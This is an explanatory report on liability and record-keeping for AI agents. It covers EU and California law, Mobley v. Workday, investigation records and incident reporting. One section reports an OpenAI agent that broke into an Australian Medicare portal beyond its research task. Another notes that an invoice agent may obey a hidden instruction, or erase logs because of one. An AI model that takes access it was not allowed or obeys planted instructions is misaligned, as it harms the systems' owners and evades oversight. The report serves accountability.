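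The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product safety laws, such as medical devices. The reasons given include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model with a newer one would count as a significant change. Vendors do this often, so the answer could determine how many older systems stay exempt.

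The AI Act protects people partly through the threat of fines, but Articles 14 and 26 don't give an injured person compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, provides for compensation by making manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if they weren't negligent. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

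Only individuals can claim under this directive, and only for death or injury, damage to property, loss or corruption of data, and losses that follow from these. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. The pump manufacturer therefore can't claim for money sent to a fraudster, and PocketOS couldn't have claimed for its deleted bookings. Someone might have a claim if a defective storage agent destroyed their family photographs.

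The directive makes it easier for eligible claimants to prove what happened inside a complex system. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or its causal link to the damage when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

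Under the directive, manufacturers can't use contracts to escape or limit their liability to the injured person, and they can't pay less because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. But companies can still divide the cost among themselves. For example, a large manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover its losses from that firm.

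California's AB 316 bars a defense close to the argument in Moffatt. Under the new rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still argue that the harm had another cause or was unforeseeable and, according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*, present evidence that someone else was at fault.

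The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow. An injured person still has to show grounds for liability, such as negligence, and the ban doesn't divide the loss between vendor and deployer. A manufacturer in California could not tell its supplier that the agent acted on its own, but it could still accuse the agent's vendor of designing it badly.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is advice, and ignoring it does not in itself break any law. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's announcement, describes it as guidance and emphasises that humans are "ultimately accountable". CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) says it covers assessing and limiting risks in advance, making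 humans meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and the responsibilities of end users. The framework may still matter in a dispute, because a court deciding whether a firm took reasonable care could look at published advice on what care involves.

### Mobley v. Workday

A case in the United States could make some vendors directly liable to the people their software assesses. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, which sells personnel software to employers, alleging that its AI recommendation system discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Four others over forty have joined him and say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time without an interview, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*.

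Workday did not employ the applicants and wasn't going to, but discrimination law can also apply to an employer's agents. In this legal sense, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf, not an AI agent. Law and the Workplace's *AI bias lawsuit against Workday reaches next stage* (2025) explains that in July 2024 the court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday may be liable as an employer's agent.

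The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley. It argued that Workday functioned as an employment agency because it decided which candidates to reject or advance before employers saw them, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). If Workday's system did this, it would be artificial to treat the company as only a supplier of tools. The argument would be much weaker if the system only sorted a list that recruiters then read in full.

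In May 2025 the court allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action. Workday objected that its system's effects could differ between employers, but the court found that Mobley had alleged a common policy of using the system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". The ruling lets Mobley notify others in a similar position so they can join, and Workday can contest the collective action again after both sides exchange evidence, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains.

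No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, concludes that a March 2026 order changed little. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) reports that the case was still pending in April.

A victory for Mobley would not make every vendor liable for its customers' losses, because the case depends on discrimination laws that the invoice dispute doesn't involve. The court's reasoning could influence other cases in which a vendor's software makes decisions its customer used to make. A contract that puts all liability on the employer would not stop a rejected applicant from suing the vendor, and the employer could remain liable even if the vendor were found liable too.

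### The records an investigation needs

To settle the invoice dispute, someone has to reconstruct what happened, possibly months later:

| Question | What to record | What it shows in the invoice dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the task? | The request or standing rule, and the login behind each approval | Whether a clerk confirmed the new bank details |
| Which access did the agent use? | The agent's identity, its token and the person it acted for | Whether it was allowed to change supplier records |
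| What did it see? | The original email and scan, and the supplier record before the change | Whether it misread a number, copied a false one or obeyed a hidden instruction |
| What did it do? | Every tool call, with its inputs, result and time | When the number changed and which payments used it |
| Which version ran? | The versions of the model and software, the instructions and the settings | Whether an update or a changed setting removed a safeguard |

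A firm should also save what the approver saw. Without a record of the approval screen, an investigator can't tell whether the clerk was careless or never had a chance to notice the false number.

These records should come from the mailbox, accounting system and bank, because an agent's own log can be wrong, as it was for the pizza order. The agent also shouldn't have permission to change or delete the records, since a fault or a planted instruction could make it erase the evidence.

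Running the agent again can't replace a good record, because the result may differ and the provider may have withdrawn the version that made the mistake. A second run can show that an error is possible, but showing that it happened requires a record of the original tool calls.

Often no single party has all the records of what an agent did. The manufacturer holds its payment records, the vendor may hold the tool calls, and the model provider may know which model version ran. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control. A firm whose agent runs on the vendor's computers therefore needs a contractual right to obtain the logs before the vendor deletes them.

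Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation normally expires after ten years. By the time a claim arrives, a firm that kept its logs only as long as Article 26 requires may have deleted them, along with any evidence that might have cleared it.

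Keeping all of an agent's records for ten years would be expensive, because they would contain contracts, bank details and personal messages that the firm would have to protect from thieves. Privacy law may also require the firm to delete some of them sooner. A sensible compromise is to keep full records for several years when an action moves money or changes bank details, and for a few months when it is an ordinary lookup.

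### Telling outsiders about an agent's mistake

People can't ask for an explanation or a remedy until they know that something went wrong. An incident at an Australian government agency shows how long it can take to find out. The agent involved belonged to OpenAI, which was using it internally, so this was not an ordinary business deployment. But the agency was in much the same position as any outsider whose systems another organisation's agent has entered.

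Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents released to Australia's parliament. The agent had been asked to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

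| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Security staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |
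| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident through a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it had held a record of the agent's actions for almost two months before anyone documented the problem. Logs are of limited use unless a person or program checks them for signs of trouble.

OpenAI said in an email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Services Australia then checked its own logs to verify that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. A government submission also reported no evidence of access to patient records. The agency could check OpenAI's account only because it had kept its own records, even though its systems hadn't detected the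 intrusion in June.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, and the company said its models had taken actions it did not intend, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government also lost time, because OpenAI's email waited almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for security tips from the public and Services Australia initially rated the incident as low impact. OpenAI could have contacted a senior official directly, and Services Australia could have monitored the inbox more closely, but neither step would have made up for most of the 83 days that passed before the email.

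OpenAI has had to explain the incident, but it isn't expected to face penalties. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. The Australian Federal Police said they weren't investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, but the lack of a report doesn't establish that the access was lawful.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One recommendation was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) instead presents mandatory reporting as settled. The government is also studying whether to make failing to prevent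 harm by AI a criminal offence. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they support a duty to report incidents involving agents, according to the Romanian report *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*.

Suppose such a duty gave a company three days to report an incident after discovering it. If OpenAI discovered this one on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the access. A deadline that starts at discovery also rewards companies for not looking for incidents, unless the law requires them to monitor their agents. Head Topics reports that companies are expected to get some protection from penalties if they report on time. This could encourage honesty, but it would be a mistake to also protect them from having to compensate the people harmed.

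After the false invoice payment, the manufacturer should call the bank first, because the money can become unrecoverable within hours. It should then tell the real supplier, its insurer, and any other suppliers whose details the agent changed. It should also tell the agent's vendor, since the same fault may be diverting payments at other manufacturers. The AI Act's reporting duties probably won't cover an ordinary invoice agent even after they take effect, so a manufacturer that wants to hear about faults found elsewhere should have the vendor agree in the contract to report them.
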